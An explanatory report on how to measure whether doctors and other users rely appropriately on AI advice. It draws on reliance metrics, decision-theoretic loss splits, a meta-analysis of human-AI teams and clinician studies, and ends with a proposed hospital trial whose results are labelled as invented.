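Accepting advice as often as the system is right doesn't show that a user can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them correct, and each accepts 80. The first accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. The second accepts 64 correct and 16 wrong, or 80% of each, which is what she would average by accepting 80 at random. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, and rejecting a correct one gives the wrong answer. The first doctor therefore makes 70 + 10 = 80 correct decisions, as many as the system alone, and the second makes only 64 + 4 = 68.

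The test needs enough wrong recommendations to show whether users can tell them from right ones. Someone who accepts 80% of recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, would accept three or fewer of five wrong ones about a quarter of the time, and might look more discerning than she is. With 20 wrong recommendations, she would accept ten or fewer only about 0.3% of the time.

### Record the answer before the advice

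A doctor who accepts a correct recommendation may have reached the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. They calculate two figures:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
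- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Take 100 yes-or-no decisions in which the doctor is right 72 times on her own and the system 80 times:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 56 | 16 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 24 | 4 |

If a user switches to the system's answer in 12 of the 24 cases where only the system is right, her relative AI reliance is 50%. She accepted 68 of the system's 80 correct recommendations, or 85%, but in 56 of those cases her own answer was already right.

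On yes-or-no questions, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should add up to more than 100%. A person who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will have 30% on the first measure and 70% on the second. Any excess over 100% comes from switching more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

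| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People without explanations switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell the difference. They mostly kept their own answers. This accounts for the 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues read as a sign that this group could recognise wrong advice quite well. With highlighted words, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about 8 points. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and accuracy after the advice was not significantly better than before it in either group.

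Asking for a first answer takes time and makes people think before they see the advice, which may itself change what they do. A doctor who tells good advice from bad in the test could do worse on the ward, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The hospital can check this by showing the advice immediately in a random half of the test cases and comparing final accuracy with the other half.

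### Separate the amount of reliance from its placement

When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little, since accepting all its advice would have been better. Yet experimenters often find that most errors in such studies came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this contradiction by splitting the loss into two parts.

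They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. They then compare her result with three others:

- **The baseline** is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- **The benchmark** is the best result that someone could expect by choosing between the two in each case, given the information available.
- **The constrained benchmark** is the best result for someone who has to choose the AI's answer exactly as often as this person does.

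The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the user's actual result is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

To see the difference, take the 100 decisions above. The doctor and the system disagree on 40 patients. Suppose 30 of these are ordinary patients, where the system is right about 21, and 10 are in its weak spot, where it is right about 3. The baseline is 80 correct decisions. The benchmark is 56 + 21 + 7 = 84, for someone who can recognise the two groups and nothing more. Depending on how she handles disagreements, the doctor would on average do this well:

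| How she handles disagreements | Reliance level | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only in the weak spot | 75% | 88% | 44% | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts three quarters at random | 75% | 75% | 25% | 78 | 0 | 6 |
| Overrides in the weak spot and on a random third of the rest | 50% | 58% | 63% | 80 | 4 | 0 |
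| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 | 4 | 0 |

(Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 4 here, so a loss of 6 decisions becomes 150% of what the pair could have gained.)

The doctors in the first two rows accept the same amount of advice, but the second needs to learn where the system fails. The third already knows where it fails and needs to learn how good it is elsewhere. The best doctor keeps only 44% of her correct first answers when the system is wrong, because she follows it on all the ordinary patients, including nine it gets wrong. Pressing her to trust her own judgement more often would make her results worse.

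Guo and colleagues applied the split to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school logic questions with an AI. Participants beat the baseline in every condition, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI slightly too much, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. This supports teaching people to recognise when to accept the advice, rather than adjusting their general level of trust.

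Some of that loss may have been unavoidable. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different, and the main analysis in effect assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows who was right on each one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark an upper limit. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. A hospital will get a more realistic benchmark if it sorts cases into a few groups that its doctors can recognise.

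It should calculate the benchmark before running the test. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, the AI was so much more accurate than people that the benchmark was barely above the AI's performance alone, so no lesson or display could have helped participants beat the AI by much.

### Why studies are hard to compare

Researchers don't agree on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten simply counted accepted errors and rejected correct advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach that focuses on whether the AI's influence helps or harms. The same sequence of answers can get a different name in each:

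| First answer, advice, final answer | Simple count | Schemmer and colleagues | Influence of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

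The measures differ in their results as well as their names. The best doctor in the earlier example accepts 13 of the system's 20 errors, so her over-reliance is 65% by the simple count. If we leave out the four patients she was already wrong about, it is 9 out of 16, or 56%.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Of the 22, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance. If a warning scared people into rejecting all of the AI's advice, it would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. Sixteen reported final accuracy, which doesn't explain why a result was good or bad. Twenty tested people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

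When these studies asked participants about the AI, they mostly collected ratings of trust, usefulness or understanding. Raees and Papangelis point out that such ratings don't measure whether people rely on the AI appropriately. The ratings also can't replace participants' predictions on unseen cases.

### Do accurate mental models cause better decisions?

The assembly-line game is the main source of the idea that accurate mental models improve team performance, but it can't test the two independently. Bansal and colleagues never asked players to predict Marvin's errors. They inferred mental models from which recommendations the players accepted, and those same choices determined the players' earnings, so the two measures had to improve together.

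The inference is still reasonable inside the game, where learning when Marvin errs is the only way to improve. A doctor might also improve by getting better at judging patients or by checking everything more carefully. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) propose that people's own learning, along with their mental model of the AI, helps explain appropriate reliance. They report a relationship between learning and reliance in an experiment with 100 people. A person who has learned the task from the AI's advice will reject more of its errors even if she doesn't know where they cluster.

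The randomised teaching trials described earlier come closer to a test of causation, but their results are mixed.

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh tested the effect of giving people a mental model in a more complicated setting. Each of 80 participants managed two AI agents in a simulated storm. One agent suggested where to deliver food and the other where to place a generator, and each was right half the time. Each also produced a summary map of flooding and no-go areas. In one version of the task, the two maps always matched, but both were wrong in 6 of the 12 rounds. In the other, the agents took turns producing a wrong map, so the maps conflicted whenever one was wrong.

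Half the participants in each version read instructions about how the agents processed information and how this affected the maps. When the maps matched, the instructions did not significantly affect decision quality (*p* = 0.84). When the maps conflicted, participants *without* the instructions made significantly better decisions on average. They also took longer and looked at more information. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made these participants more vigilant, while the instructions initially gave the others an "illusion of understanding".

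Informed participants improved significantly over the 12 rounds, by about 1.0 points per round on a 100-point scale. Uninformed participants improved by 0.6 points per round, which was not significant. Narayanan and Feigh take this as a sign of long-term benefit, but both slopes have a margin of about 0.4. If that is the standard error, the difference between the slopes could easily be due to chance. Informed participants also accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but were no better at accepting the right ones.

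These results give reason not to assume that information about an AI will improve decisions, but they don't show that accurate mental models are useless. Nobody tested what participants believed after reading the instructions, so some may not have understood them. When the maps matched but were wrong, participants had no correct map to turn to, so knowing that the agents made mistakes could help only a little. The informed group found the work less demanding when the maps conflicted, and they decided faster in both versions. Faster decisions could be useful when time is scarce, even if they are no more accurate.

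### How people and AI do together on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on team performance. It combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points worse.

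| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that create content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

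AI therefore helped people on average, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Which comparison matters depends on the hospital's options. If the law or the hospital's own rules don't allow the system to decide alone, the hospital may only need doctors to do better with the system than without it.

The experiments' results varied widely, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the variation. Whether the AI showed its confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues did not report how well users knew the AI's errors, so their meta-analysis can't show whether accurate mental models help.

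They hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, which would explain why human-AI pairs gained in one group of experiments and lost in the other. Cabrera and colleagues' results with bird photographs and hotel reviews fit this pattern.

But the same pattern can appear when people's ability to judge advice doesn't change at all. Suppose someone switches to the AI's answer in 35% of the disagreements where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. Each kind of task has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which both she and the AI would get 60 right and 10 wrong on their own. They disagree on the other 30:

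| Task | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person is better | 20 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 81.5 |
| AI is better | 10 | 20 | 70 | 80 | 76 |

She beats both in the first task and falls short of the AI in the second, though her responses to right advice and to wrong advice are the same across the two tasks. Sticking to her own answers hurts her performance much more when the AI is usually right. To tell which explanation is correct, experimenters would have to report how often people switched when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

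All these experiments predate the strongest current models. Where a newer AI now outperforms its users, the losses in the bottom row of the meta-analysis may better predict what will happen if users keep the final say and rely on the AI no more wisely than before.

Alternatively, the organisation can divide the work in advance so that users don't have to recognise the error boundary themselves. Only three of the experiments did this. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

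### Professionals at work on realistic cases

Most of the evidence so far comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians (4 medical graduates and 14 senior medical students) who marked medical terms in real patient notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. For 13 of the clinicians, the system suggested ten labels for each term, and they could search for another if none was right.

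The researchers secretly removed the correct label from some of the lists that seven of the clinicians saw. These seven searched further at the following rates:

| Correct label | Share of terms for which they searched |
|---|---|
| In the list | 17% |
| Missing because the system hadn't found it | 82% |
| Missing because the researchers had removed it | 73% |

The clinicians mostly noticed when the list was inadequate, but less often when the system would normally have found the label, a statistically significant difference. They found and correctly labelled 53% of the terms whose labels had been removed from the list, compared with 76% among clinicians who saw the full list or no list. Levy and colleagues conclude that the clinicians had learned what to expect from the system and settled for a poorer label when it unexpectedly failed to suggest the right one.

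This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the clinicians' expectations from their searches. Even with no theory of when the system fails, a clinician can see that none of ten labels fits. The terms also differed between the last two rows, and the remaining labels may have been more tempting where the researchers had removed the right one. The researchers could have measured expectations directly by asking the clinicians beforehand whether the list would contain the correct label.

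In a second stage, the system marked some terms and filled in their labels in advance. The clinicians corrected wrong labels but were slower to reject wrongly marked terms, and they added fewer terms of their own. They didn't notice this change and thought they had been thorough, so asking them whether the system had made them careless would not have revealed it.

Two other findings from professional work also don't, by themselves, show whether people could have predicted the errors. Levy and colleagues cite a study in which a decision aid helped weaker radiologists and made the best ones worse. The best radiologists have the most correct answers that an aid could lead them to change, so this could happen even if they understood the aid's errors at least as well as their colleagues did. Narayanan and Feigh mention evidence that people are less likely to follow a recommendation when the risk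 score behind it is wrong. That is encouraging, but people may have noticed that the score didn't fit the other facts of the case.

### A trial that measures the link

A hospital could test the link between doctors' beliefs about the system and their decisions with it by measuring those beliefs in a trial of its lessons. It would randomly divide its doctors into three groups. The first group learns about the system's weak spot. The second gets only a general warning that the system makes mistakes and needs checking, because vigilance alone may improve decisions, as it may have done in the storm experiment. The third gets no lesson until after the trial. All three groups then predict the system's errors on one set of cases, decide a second set without the system, and decide a third set with it.

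These invented results are for young patients with low blood pressure, where the system is right 40% of the time:

| | Lesson | General warning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance that the system is right | 48% | 80% | 88% |
| Correct without the system | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Switch to the system's answer when they disagree | 15% | 60% | 85% |
| Correct with the system | 78% | 58% | 47% |

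The doctors who get the lesson predict the system's accuracy better, follow its advice less and make better decisions. They are no better at judging patients without the system, so learning the task doesn't explain the gain. General caution doesn't explain all of it either, because the doctors who get only the warning improve much less.

The doctors might still be overriding the system because they were told to, without believing that it is weak there. The hospital can test this with a lesson that describes the system's accuracy but doesn't tell them what to do. It also needs the same figures for young patients with normal blood pressure, to check whether the lesson group now overrides good advice there too.
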